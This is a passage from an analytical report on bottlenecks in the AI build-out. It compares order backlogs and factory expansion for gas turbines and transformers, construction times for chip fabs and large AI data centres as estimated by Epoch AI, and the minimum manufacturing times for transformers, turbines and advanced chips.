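Both industries have had long slumps. Turbine makers had too many factories for their orders for much of the past decade, according to Turbomachinery Magazine. Transformer manufacturing has historically had low profit margins. Cavada puts average world demand for gas-fired capacity in the decade before the pandemic at 30 GW a year, which is as much as GE Vernova alone plans to make in 2030.

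Demand could fall again. Siemens Energy now expects 110 to 120 GW of new gas turbines a year worldwide, and counts 70 to 80 GW of that as a "base market" that would exist without data centres. If manufacturers built enough factories to meet the whole forecast and demand from data centres and AI then disappeared, about a third of their capacity would stand idle.

*Siemens Energy will Tempo nach Rekordjahr hoch halten* (cash.ch, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy's shares had fallen on fears of stricter AI regulation in the United States. The company's chief executive, Christian Bruch, responded that data centres are only part of the business. Siemens Energy added about 5,000 jobs in its 2026 financial year, but Bruch said it was too early to tell whether hiring would continue until 2030. According to dpa, he wants to use the steady growth to avoid restructuring.

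Strazik expects GE Vernova to need some of its new capacity for repairs by the mid-2030s, which would partly protect the company if orders for new turbines fell. Its largest turbines need a major overhaul about every four years when they run around the clock. About 130 of them are running now, and customers have commissioned or contracted for 325 in total. Sizing the expansion partly for repairs makes it less risky than one that depends on the boom continuing, but also smaller.

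An analyst recalled on the July call that GE Vernova had spoken of adding capacity once its contracts exceeded about five years of output. The 116 GW under contract equal 5.8 years of output at 20 GW a year, but only 3.9 years at the 30 GW a year planned for 2030, so by that rule, too, the plan is already enough. Strazik said on the same call that heavy-duty supply and demand look balanced over the next five to six years, while Siemens Energy calls the market "supply-constrained". Both can be true, because a manufacturer that expects to fill its factories may call the market balanced even if customers have to wait five years.

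Manufacturers also benefit financially from long queues. GE Vernova's turbine orders in the first half of 2026 were priced more than 20 percent higher than those of late 2025, partly because the equipment mix was different. Siemens Energy says customers will pay extra for fast delivery because speed currently matters more to them than efficiency. A manufacturer that doubled its output would sell more turbines but lose some of that premium. All three manufacturers are expanding, and there is no direct evidence that any of them is holding back output to protect the premium, but none has a strong financial reason to eliminate its queue.

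To expand, manufacturers need more than money and a willingness to take risks. Turbines need large castings and forgings from outside suppliers, and GE Vernova expects the parts for its 2028 increase to arrive during 2027. It began hiring workers for the increase to 20 GW well over a year ahead, and paid them to train beside experienced staff before there was enough work for them. New machines typically take 6 to 12 months to reach their planned output, according to MarketBeat. Transformer makers depend on copper and on grain-oriented electrical steel, which is used in the transformer's core, and prices for both have swung sharply. US tariffs have since raised the cost of imported metal and imported transformers. If the suppliers of steel or castings don't expand, work in a second assembly hall would also stop for lack of parts.

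### Better forecasts and purchase guarantees

AI could help manufacturers predict demand, but a better forecast doesn't always lead to more factories. Suppose a transformer plant costs $400 million and takes three years to build. It earns $100 million a year after running costs during the boom and nothing afterwards. If the boom lasts another ten years, the plant earns $700 million over seven years. If the boom lasts only five, the plant earns $200 million over two years, which is half of what it cost to build.

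A manufacturer that considers the two outcomes equally likely expects to earn $450 million on average, slightly more than the plant costs before interest. But it has an even chance of losing $200 million, so a company that remembers the last slump may well decide not to build. A reliable forecast of a long boom would persuade it to build, while one of a short boom would persuade it not to, and buyers would keep waiting for the next five years.

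A purchase guarantee moves the risk from the manufacturer to the guarantor. If a government or a group of large buyers promised to buy enough to keep the plant busy for at least four years after it opened, the plant would earn back its cost even if the boom ended early. They would have to decide whether shorter waits now are worth the risk of paying for transformers they don't need later.

Down payments already provide some of this security. GE Vernova is paying for its expansion with customers' deposits, and it has collected more than half the value of a contract with the Japanese investor SoftBank for almost 8 GW of equipment at one site in Ohio. But deposits cover only the turbines in the contract. A guarantee for later years would protect the manufacturer if too few orders followed.

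Forecasts may help more further down the supply chain. A foundry that knows in 2026 how many turbine castings its customers will need in 2029 can train people and order equipment before it becomes the bottleneck. A manufacturer that can tell which reservations will fall through can offer those slots early to customers whose sites are ready, though this would raise throughput only if the slots would otherwise go unused.

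How many turbines AI companies need in 2032 depends partly on laws that no one has written and investment decisions those companies haven't made, so better forecasting can't remove all of the uncertainty. The companies could remove some of it by committing to buy turbines. Turbine makers would learn more from those commitments than from any estimate of the companies' plans.

None of these measures shortens the new factory's construction time. In the example, buyers would still wait three years for its first transformer. Faster turbine production would help only customers who are ready to install the turbines. Strazik said that the pace of orders now depends partly on how quickly customers can secure construction contractors, and some customers are already trying to book them for the early 2030s.

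### Smaller turbines, engines, fuel cells and batteries

Customers who can't wait for a large turbine can buy aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from aircraft engines and are smaller and quicker to install. Strazik gave an example in which one ships 24 months before a heavy-duty turbine. It might be running 6 months after shipment, compared with 18 for the larger machine, so the customer would have its first power three years earlier. Some of GE Vernova's customers are buying both and plan to run the small turbines until the large ones are ready.

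But a queue is also forming for aeroderivatives. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivatives and shipped 16, and took orders for 52 heavy-duty turbines and shipped 13. Orders were about four times shipments for both, although some orders came from customers who already had reservations. If this ratio continues, the smaller machines will lose much of their advantage in delivery time.

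Less is known about how much the manufacturers of still smaller equipment can deliver. Strazik said he has a clear view of heavy-duty capacity across the industry for the next six years, but finds it harder to judge how much the makers of much smaller machines will add. Those makers could expand quickly enough to reduce demand for large turbines, or they could run into the same shortages of parts.

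Piston engines are another option, and some US data centres already run partly on diesel generators, dpa reports. The engines come as separate units, so a site can start with a few and add more. Noise and air pollution limit where they can run for long periods. Bruch questioned whether some of the present installations are a sensible way to generate electricity, though it was unclear whether he meant diesel.

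Fuel cells produce electricity from gas by a chemical reaction, without burning it. GE Vernova is building an automated production line for its own design and spending 2026 and part of 2027 testing how long the cells last. It doesn't expect serious talks with customers before 2027. A customer who needs power sooner would have to choose a product another company already sells and join that company's queue.

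Batteries can't replace a power plant, because someone has to generate the electricity to charge them. Running a 100 MW data centre for a full day would take 2,400 MWh of storage, while covering a 50 MW shortfall for four hours at peak demand would take only 200 MWh. Batteries are therefore most useful to a customer who can get a grid connection by agreeing to draw less power at busy times.

Nearly all of these substitutes still need a transformer, switchgear or both before a large site can use the power. Solid-state transformers, which use electronic switches to convert the voltage, may eventually help meet this need. GE Vernova has built a 5 MW prototype and plans to deliver it to a large data-centre company in late 2026. A 100 MW data centre would need at least 20 units of that size, and GE Vernova expects its first orders in 2027 at the earliest.

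## Construction times of chip plants and AI data centres

Many of the turbines and transformers on order will supply AI data centres, which also need chips. A new chip factory, or fab, has taken a little under two years on average from the start of construction to first production. One AI data centre reached a gigawatt in under 16 months, though others have taken more than two years.

### Fabs built from 1990 to 2020

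The broadest evidence on fab construction times comes from *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). VerWey used an industry database to measure how long companies took to build about 635 greenfield fabs (fabs on empty sites) between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days, or about 22 months.

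| Region | Average, in days | In months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 21 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| The Americas | 736 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |

Average fab construction times changed in some countries between the 1990s and the 2010s. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. Taiwan's rose from 610 days to 703 in the 2000s, then fell to 642 in the 2010s. China's fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, when companies built 95 fabs there. In the 2010s, an American fab took on average about 1.4 times as long to build as a Taiwanese one.

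VerWey blames American permitting for part of the slowdown. His data can't really test this, because he measures from the start of construction and so leaves out time spent on permits needed before then. Permits for things like the chemicals and gases a fab uses can still delay it later. But with only 22 American fabs in the decade, a few slow ones could have raised the average. American builders, who start about two fabs a year, also get less practice than builders who start nearly ten.

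VerWey's construction times may also end before a fab reaches full output. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, which draws on data from the same industry association, counts a fab as "in production" from its first silicon, the trial wafers that engineers run to check the equipment. If VerWey's dates follow a similar rule, full output could come many months later. His sample also excludes expansions of existing fabs, which large manufacturers often prefer and which may be quicker because the site already has power, water and staff.

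### Fabs in 2025 and 2026

Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, reports a larger gap between countries. According to Semiconductor Digest, Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz said in a talk that a fab takes 38 months to build in the United States and 34 in Europe. He compared these with one very large fab in Taiwan that took about 20 months.

The American figure runs from permitting and design to the point where the fab can start making wafers, so it should be longer than VerWey's 918 days, or 30 months. Permits and design could plausibly account for the extra eight months, though the two figures cover different projects. The article gives no starting point for the Taiwanese figure. If it was measured from the start of construction, the fab took about as long as the Taiwanese average for the 2010s, and part of the twofold gap comes from the different starting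 points.

Blaschitz attributes Taiwan's speed mainly to experience. He said Taiwanese crews can work from drawings that leave out half of what a Western crew would need. A large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of construction work, the equivalent of nearly 9,000 people working full time for two years, so the number of experienced workers matters a great deal. He also recommends "virtual commissioning", in which engineers test a computer model of the fab during design to find conflicts before construction starts. He did not estimate how much time this would save.

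The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has gained some of this experience in Arizona, where it announced its first fab in 2020. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) puts the construction time of the early American projects at up to three years. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the first fab was contributing to profits but still increasing its output.

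TSMC's second Arizona fab is moving faster than planned. The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027* reports that in January 2026, under pressure from American customers, TSMC brought volume production forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027. UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期* reports that by mid-October workers had finished the building and were installing the equipment. TSMC now expects volume production to start in the third quarter of 2027. That leaves nine to eleven months between a finished building and volume production, most of it for fitting out the fab.

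Hartware also reports that TSMC has cut its construction time for fabs abroad from about six quarters to four or five. The new figure probably covers only the building, since the equipment in Arizona takes most of another year. The third Arizona fab should receive its first equipment in September 2027, and crews were preparing the site of the fourth in July 2026.

The schedules of other TSMC projects have depended on demand as well as the pace of construction. In January 2026 the company had begun a second fab in Japan and was making progress on one in Dresden, but said that the start of production at both would depend on the market. By October it had settled on 2028 for the start of production at the Japanese fab. Waiting for customers raises a region's average construction time just as slow building does.

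### Is two years a floor?

Average construction times differ by no more than about six and a half months between regions, even though wages, building rules and climates differ greatly between Japan, Europe and Southeast Asia. Size also seems to matter little. For fabs that can process at least 100,000 wafers a month, VerWey found average construction times ranging from 655 days in China to 731 in Taiwan, close to the average for fabs of all sizes.

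If the amount of work determined construction time, these giant fabs should have taken much longer to build. It seems more likely that the critical path is about the same length in every fab, and that companies put more people and machines on the bigger ones. A minimum construction time would produce this pattern.

But an average doesn't show how quickly a fab can be built. Suppose one region builds ten fabs in 22 months each, while another builds five in 13 months each and five in 31 months each. Both average 22 months, but the second region's fabs show that 13 months is possible. VerWey's regional averages are compatible with either case.

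Similar averages can also have causes other than a floor. Fabs everywhere buy much of their equipment from the same few manufacturers, so a queue at one of them delays projects on several continents. Companies that compete in the same market may also stop paying for extra speed at about the same point. TSMC cut several months from the schedule for its second Arizona fab when customers asked, so those months can't have been part of a floor.

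The averages set an upper limit on the shortest possible build time. Japanese fabs took 584 days on average, so at least one must have taken that long or less. The shortest possible time for that fab was therefore at most 19 months from the start of construction, although an older fab may have been simpler than a modern one. The same reasoning gives a limit of 21 months for Taiwan in the 2010s. How far the shortest possible time falls below these limits depends on the individual steps of making and installing the equipment.

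### How Epoch AI dates a data centre

No comparable industry database exists for the largest AI data centres, so Epoch AI, a research institute, reconstructs their histories from three kinds of evidence, described in its *Methodology*. Satellite images show when crews clear the land, finish a roof or install cooling equipment. Permits show how many buildings and backup generators the owner plans. Companies sometimes announce how many chips they have installed or when a building opened.

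The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of power, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Researchers count the cooling units, estimate from their size and number of fans how much heat they can remove, and work back to the power of the computers. Epoch calls this IT power. Facility power covers the whole site, including the cooling, and follows from

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

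where peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio between the two at full capacity. Epoch normally uses 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. A site with 1 GW of facility power therefore has only about 710 to 830 MW for its computers.

Epoch AI records three milestones for each site:

1. **Construction kickoff**, when images or permits show that crews have started clearing land or building.
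2. **First operational**, when there are signs that the site is using power for computing. Without better evidence, Epoch assumes that this happens 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't there yet.
3. **The 1 GW threshold**, when facility power first reaches 1 GW, even if the owner plans to keep building.

The first milestone is fairly reliable because free satellite images are available every few days in clear weather. The other two are less reliable. Epoch expects about 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and a building can look finished from above months before its computers are running. On 17 April 2026, Epoch credited OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 0.6 GW of facility power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) explains that Epoch halved the figure six days later because Oracle, which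 owns the chips, had said that only 200 MW was running. Two of the four buildings that Epoch had counted weren't yet in use.

### Projected and achieved dates

When Epoch AI launched its database of frontier data centres in November 2025, it gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW, based largely on projections. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) named five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of facility power in the first seven months of 2026. The one-year figure was a plan by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI.

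The table compares those projections with Epoch AI's later estimates. It converts IT power to facility power using Epoch's usual factors of 1.2 and 1.4, except at Abilene, where Epoch estimates each building separately. The last column gives Epoch's figures for IT power in late November 2026.

| Site | 1 GW of facility power projected for | Reached | Months from land clearing | Latest IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
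| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 25 | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | By mid-June 2026 | 15 | 1,246 MW |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026 | Not reached | – | 636 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | Not reached | – | 676 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | About November 2026 | 29 | 824 MW |

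All five projected dates were too early, although Epoch made the projections only two to eight months ahead, when much of the construction was already visible in satellite images. The three sites that have passed 1 GW took between 15 and 29 months, well within the original range. But these times leave out the two slow sites, which have not yet passed 1 GW, much as the median times for grid connections leave out power plants that are still waiting to connect.

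Amazon's New Carlisle site came closest to the projection. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, its IT power rose from 626 MW in December 2025 to 910 MW in March 2026, which corresponds to about 1.1 GW for the whole site. A separate satellite analysis in Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* also shows the site passing 1 GW in March.

Epoch measures the project's length from February 2024, when crews started clearing land, but DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) says that construction started in September 2024. Counting from the later date gives 18 months to reach 1 GW instead of 25. Epoch estimates that IT power alone didn't reach 1 GW until around October 2026.

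**Colossus 2.** In January 2026 The News International's *Elon Musk's xAI launches world's first Gigawatt AI supercluster* reported that the site had passed 1 GW, less than 11 months after land clearing. The satellite evidence doesn't support this. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* mentions an analysis that found enough cooling for only about 350 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts IT power at 239 MW in January (about 335 MW for the whole site), 490 MW in April and 946 MW by mid-June. The site therefore passed 1 GW between April and June, at least two months later than Epoch had projected.

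Colossus 2 was still the fastest of the five, partly because the company didn't start from nothing. Land clearing began beside an existing building. Cleanview notes that another building is a former warehouse, and that the company generates power on the site of an old Mississippi power plant that still had its high-voltage lines. Because the project is partly a retrofit, its 15 months are a poor guide to how long a greenfield site would take.

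ServerNews reports that Mississippi's environmental regulator sought about $6.1 million in penalties for three sites, saying the company had begun earthworks before the required stormwater permit covered them. That is less than 0.02 percent of the $35.8 billion that Epoch estimates the data centre had cost by June. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is also suing over gas turbines that it says the company built and ran without permits. If these claims are right, the company saved some of its time by skipping checks meant to protect people living nearby.

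Crews began clearing land for the Abilene data centre at the end of May 2024, and the first of its eight buildings was running 16 months later. Cleanview reports that building permits listed March 2026 as the finish date for the third and fourth buildings, but that neither was online by June. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* instead dates their opening to late May.

In September Oracle said it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW of IT power. Epoch estimates that each building has 147 MW of facility power, so six provide about 880 MW and the site needed a seventh to pass 1 GW. Epoch dates the last two buildings to early November, but it inferred this by comparing them with an earlier building's progress, and Oracle hadn't announced a date.

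Epoch had called the Fayetteville site a borderline case. The first two buildings began operating in October 2025, which The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI 'superfactory' opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) confirms, and two more followed in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* forecasts no growth beyond 636 MW of IT power. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 890 MW for the whole site, so the projection was wrong about the project's size as well as its speed.

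**Prometheus.** Meta sped up construction by putting computers in weatherproof tents, but the power supply wasn't ready in time. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, twelve tents in the north of the site looked finished at the end of August 2026 but had no power from the gas plants meant to supply them. Six of the tents were due to start running by the end of November. Epoch's cautious estimate for the other six is July 2028, when another gas plant should be ready, so they could stand idle for almost two years.

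Epoch now projects that Prometheus will reach 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2027, depending on the conversion factor, and 1 GW of IT power in July 2028. It is hard to say how long the project will have taken by then because its start date is unclear. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that it began as an ordinary data centre in 2017 and changed course in early 2025, while Epoch's current timeline starts in April 2022.

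A sixth site, Microsoft's data centre in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, has also been delayed. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected it to be complete by September 2027. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the second quarter of 2028 as the date for the full 2,263 MW of IT power, of which 369 MW was running in July 2026.

### Power supply and construction speed

Both Abilene and Prometheus use gas plants on or near the site, which let the owners avoid waiting for a full grid connection. Cleanview reports that the developer Crusoe received a permit for a 360 MW gas plant in Abilene within six days of applying. Crusoe ordered aeroderivative turbines because large turbines had lead times of up to seven years. During its first winter, the Abilene site went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling.

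New Carlisle, which uses grid power, was the first to reach 1 GW. Cleanview concludes that OpenAI's strategy may not have been the fastest, and it was certainly expensive. Crusoe's chief executive has put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips, compared with $9 to 11 billion for a typical building without its own power plant.

One comparison isn't enough to show which approach is faster. New Carlisle's timeline starts with land clearing and leaves out any earlier work on its grid connection. A developer who first applied for a grid connection in the month clearing began might have waited years longer. Abilene also had a head start because the site had had a 200 MW substation since 2022. Data-centre timelines that begin with land clearing can omit some of the longest steps described in the earlier sections.

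The opening date of Meta's Prometheus data centre depended on the gas plant, not on the last six tents. Better planning could have saved Meta the cost of building the tents so early, or shown that the crews were more useful elsewhere. To open sooner, Meta would have had to find another source of power or get the plant finished earlier.

### Why a data centre can open before a fab

The fastest data centres start operating sooner than a typical fab. Colossus 2 was running its first chips less than 8 months after land clearing, and New Carlisle and Abilene opened their first buildings after about 16 months, compared with regional averages of 19 to 26 months for fabs. But the first buildings in Fayetteville took 30 months, as long as the average American fab of the 2010s. The samples also differ, since Epoch follows a few of the world's best-funded projects, while VerWey's average covers hundreds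 of fabs over thirty years.

A data centre is a simpler building than a fab. Its computers need power, cooling and protection from the weather, so owners can house them in warehouses and even tents. A fab needs a cleanroom, ground with very little vibration and, by one estimate VerWey cites, around five million gallons of water a day, so converting an ordinary warehouse into a fab would be far harder.

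A data centre can also open in parts. Each building in Abilene holds 103 MW of IT power and can start work while crews are still finishing the next one. In a fab, a wafer passes through many different machines before it becomes a chip, so the fab can't produce any chips until engineers have at least one working machine for every step. They can add more machines later to raise output.

The most complicated equipment in a data centre arrives ready to use. Servers and network equipment make up about two thirds of a data centre's cost, by Epoch AI's estimate, and need relatively little work once workers have connected them to power, cooling and the network. Fabs also buy their machines from other companies, but engineers must then adjust each one and test the whole sequence. A data centre's timeline doesn't include the time a fab spent making its chips.

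The short construction time for data centres therefore depends on existing fabs having chips to sell. TSMC scheduled the fifth phase of its Arizona site to break ground on 4 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026). If it takes as long as the average Taiwanese fab of the 2010s, it will start production in September 2028, or in June 2029 at the American average for that decade. A data centre begun on the same day could open its first building in April 2028 at Abilene's pace, but it would have to buy its chips from fabs already running.

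TSMC can increase the supply somewhat sooner without new buildings. UDN reports that the company is converting equipment in Taiwan from an older generation of chips to the more advanced 3-nanometre process, and shifting work between production lines. Better planning could help with both. But each converted machine stops making older chips, so customers' need for those chips limits the gain.

The largest data centres can grow rapidly in size without each one taking less time to build. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled about every 10 months since mid-2024. New Carlisle took 25 months to pass 1 GW of facility power, enough time for two and a half doublings. A company starting a 25-month build today would have to plan a site nearly six times as large as the current record holder to hold the record when it finishes. It would also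 have to order the power equipment and chips years before knowing whether the trend will last.

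## Manufacturing and testing steps that set a minimum time

In 2010, American factories delivered large power transformers an average of 5 to 12 months after the order. By mid-2025, buyers expected to wait 29 months or more. The manufacturing steps are still the same, so the 2010 figure roughly indicates how long delivery would take without today's queue.

The pace of the remaining work depends mainly on chemistry or heat flow, required tests, the supply of skilled workers, and machines that someone has to build first. All four affect transformers, gas turbines and advanced chips, though their relative importance varies by product.

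### A large power transformer

A power transformer consists of a steel core and copper windings inside a tank of oil. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014), the source of the 2010 figure, divides production into seven steps: design, building the core, winding the coils and fitting them to it, drying, building the tank, final assembly and testing. Manufacturers make about 1.3 transformers from each design on average, so almost every order starts with new drawings.

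The manufacturer Taishan Transformer allows 1 to 2 weeks for design, 2 to 4 for the core and coils, 1 to 2 for assembly, and 1 for filling the tank with oil and testing. It puts the total at 6 to 10 weeks. These figures come from sales material and probably describe smaller units than those at a power station, but they suggest that the steps inside the factory take weeks rather than years.

Drying is the step that workers can do least to hurry. Paper and pressboard insulation naturally holds 8 to 10 percent of its weight in water, according to Virginia Transformer, and water weakens it. Workers therefore heat the core and windings in an oven and pump out the air. With the conventional method this can take more than 7 days for a 220 kV transformer, and longer for larger ones, according to Your Electrical Guide, a technical website. The time that water needs to diffuse out is roughly

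t ≈ d² / D

where d is the thickness of insulation the water has to cross, and D measures how easily it moves through the material. Insulation twice as thick takes about four times as long to dry. Heat raises D, but too much heat damages the paper. Virginia Transformer uses vapour-phase drying, in which hot solvent vapour condenses on the insulation and warms it faster than air would. The same step appears in Prolec GE Waukesha's *Reliable Manufacturing Process* (2024).

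The tank has to be ready before drying ends, or the insulation starts to absorb moisture again. After final assembly, engineers check the transformer's voltage ratio, power rating and impedance. To test for overheating, they run it until the oil stops getting warmer, which takes many hours in a unit that weighs hundreds of tons. If the transformer fails a test, workers may have to open the tank, repair the windings and dry them again.

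Parts from other companies can take longer than all of this. A high-voltage bushing, the insulated fitting that carries a conductor through the tank wall, can take up to five months to arrive, and manufacturers usually customise it for each transformer. *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) names bushings and tap changers, which adjust the voltage, as the parts that most often hold up a build. It also puts the average utilisation of large-transformer factories worldwide at only about 70 percent. Some of that idle capacity may be due to missing parts, and some to buyers who can't or won't order from the factories that have room.

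For transport, crews drain the transformer's oil and remove its bushings and radiators. It can still weigh up to 410 tons, and in 2014 North America had only about 30 rail cars that could carry such loads. Moving it by road requires a permit from every state on the route, and sometimes engineers must inspect the bridges first. At the site, crews reassemble the transformer, refill it with oil and test it again.

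The Energy Department says a large transformer takes more than six months to manufacture. Average deliveries as short as five months are hard to reconcile with that unless those units were smaller. Five to eight months from order to delivery is a reasonable estimate for a custom transformer when neither the factory nor its suppliers have a queue. Fayyaz reports that buyers in Asia and the Pacific now wait about 12 months on average, so the minimum for a typical unit there can't be longer than that. A repeat order with every part in stock might take closer to Taishan's ten weeks.

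### A heavy gas turbine

One large gas turbine, a 280-ton Siemens model, has more than 7,000 parts, according to Assembly's *Siemens Plant Puts a Charge Into U.S. Manufacturing*. The rotor forgings and the blades in the hottest section cause most of the delay, according to experts from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in POWER's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030*.

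To make rotor parts, a forge presses large pieces of metal into shape, then heats and cools them under close control. Machinists cut the forgings to size, and assemblers stack them into a rotor. In POWER's *MD&A Positions Itself as Alternative Source for 7FA and 7EA Gas Turbine*, an engineer at MD&A, which sells replacement rotors, says the parts take "multiple years" to produce. MD&A benefits when customers order early, and the engineer didn't separate the time at the forge from the wait for a slot.

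Manufacturers grow turbine blades for the most demanding uses as single crystals, because the boundaries between crystals are weak at high temperature. The University of Cambridge's *Grown, Not Forged* explains that molten metal solidifies through a corkscrew-shaped passage in the mould until only one crystal remains and fills the blade. The metal has to cool at a controlled rate, because cooling too fast can start new crystals. Solidifying one blade takes hours, but Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX starts in-house turbine blade manufacturing to boost gas-powered generator output* says a batch of jet-engine blades takes 60 to 90 weeks, without giving a source. If that range is roughly right, nearly all the time goes to making moulds, heat treatment, machining, coating, inspection and the waits between them.

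Elon Musk says SpaceX will get generators 18 months sooner by casting its own blades. That saving would come mainly from avoiding other companies' queues, and SpaceX first has to learn to make the blades.

Assembly and testing come next. GE's plant in Greenville, South Carolina, can run a turbine at full speed and full load before shipping it, according to GE's *Greenville by the numbers*. Manufacturers can save time by overlapping factory and site work. EPRI's experts say some large turbines have left the factory without rotors or blades, which crews installed at the power station.

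Process times are harder to find for turbines than for transformers. The average lead time for a gas turbine rose from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures cited in The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. The 2021 figure already included some queueing. POWER's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* reports that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo announced an order for eight of its turbines in July 2026, with the first deliveries due in 2027, 5 to 17 months after the announcement. However, Ansaldo's model is much smaller than the largest turbines, and the company may already have had parts in hand.

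One to two years from order to delivery therefore seems plausible without a queue. If site work then takes the 18 months that GE Vernova mentions, even a customer at the front of every queue might wait two and a half years or more for power.

### An advanced chip

A chip factory builds circuits on a silicon wafer one layer at a time. For a typical layer, machines deposit a material, coat it with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern through a mask, etch away what isn't needed, and clean and inspect the result. An advanced process takes 600 to more than 1,000 steps, according to *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, a 2017 Semiconductor Engineering article.

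Chip factories, or fabs, measure their speed in days per mask layer. The average was 1 to 1.5 days, and the best fabs took 0.8. A chip with 80 layers would take 80 to 120 days at the average pace and 64 at the best. Fabs have since adopted extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which can print fine patterns in fewer exposures. A director at ASML, which makes the machines, expected EUV to save at least a month on one generation of chips.

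Designs have also become more complex, so total times have stayed long. An average wafer takes about 12 weeks to make and an advanced one takes 14 to 20, according to 2021 figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association quoted by EmbeddedRelated, an engineering website. Cutting up the wafer, packaging the chips and testing them can take another 6 weeks. One manufacturer of simpler chips said in 2013 that it could do these last steps in 3 weeks or less.

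Wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting for a machine. Each wafer returns to the same types of machine many times, and owners keep expensive machines busy, so queues form at those machines. Wafers also wait for each other, because they travel in lots of 25. A scanner may need only one minute per wafer, but 45 minutes can pass before a robot takes the lot away.

Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, is trying to remove much of this waiting by processing wafers individually at every step. It claims that its most advanced wafers will take 50 days instead of the usual 120, and urgent lots 15 (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). Slides by Ishimaru, of Rapidus, show simulated reductions of 40 to 60 percent, but the simulation dates from 2000. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* points out that some machines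 handle fewer wafers this way, which raises costs and could lengthen production.

Rapidus hasn't yet demonstrated its claimed times in mass production. Urgent lots are also fast partly because they overtake other lots, so a fab can't give every customer the 15-day service unless it leaves much of its equipment idle. Waiting takes up more than half of the industry's 14 to 20 weeks, so processing itself probably takes less than 7 to 10 weeks. The Rapidus claim would put the minimum nearer 2 weeks.

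### Starting up a new fab

A large new fab can have 2,000 machines, according to Semiconductor Digest, each with about 50 connections for power, gases, water and other supplies. That makes about 100,000 connections to fit and check.

According to Converge Digest (2025), Rapidus broke ground on its first fab in September 2023 and received its first EUV machine in December 2024. Engineers made the first test exposures in April 2025 and started the first lot of wafers in June, about six months after the machine arrived. They had working transistors 12 days after starting the lot, though a test transistor needs far fewer steps than a finished chip.

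Rapidus plans to start volume production in the second half of the 2027 fiscal year, more than two years after its first transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets 2nm mass production in 2027*. TSMC's second Arizona fab should need less than half that long after its building was finished, but TSMC already makes that generation of chips in Taiwan. Rapidus probably needs much of the extra time to develop a process it has never run at scale.

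Engineers improve a new process by changing a setting, running wafers and measuring how many chips work. If a wafer takes 120 days to process, they can complete three rounds in a row each year; at 50 days, they can complete seven. They can also run variants side by side and test parts of the process separately. An AI system could choose more informative experiments and so need fewer rounds, but each round would still take at least as long as processing the wafers. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* estimates that reaching a commercial yield now takes about a year for advanced chips, compared with 3 to 6 months for older types.

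### Which steps could AI shorten?

Chemistry and heat flow set the minimum time for drying insulation, growing crystals, heat-treating forgings and hardening concrete. Concrete hardens through a reaction between cement and water, and engineers usually specify its strength at 28 days. Ordinary concrete reaches about two thirds of that strength in the first week, so crews can often continue building long before day 28. With software that predicts strength from temperature readings, they could know exactly when to continue. A faster-hardening mix also helps, except in thick foundations, where the reaction can produce heat faster than it escapes and crack the concrete.

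A second drying oven lets a factory make more transformers, but each one still needs a week of drying. Builders can cast concrete parts elsewhere while crews prepare the site, so the hardening time doesn't add to the construction schedule.

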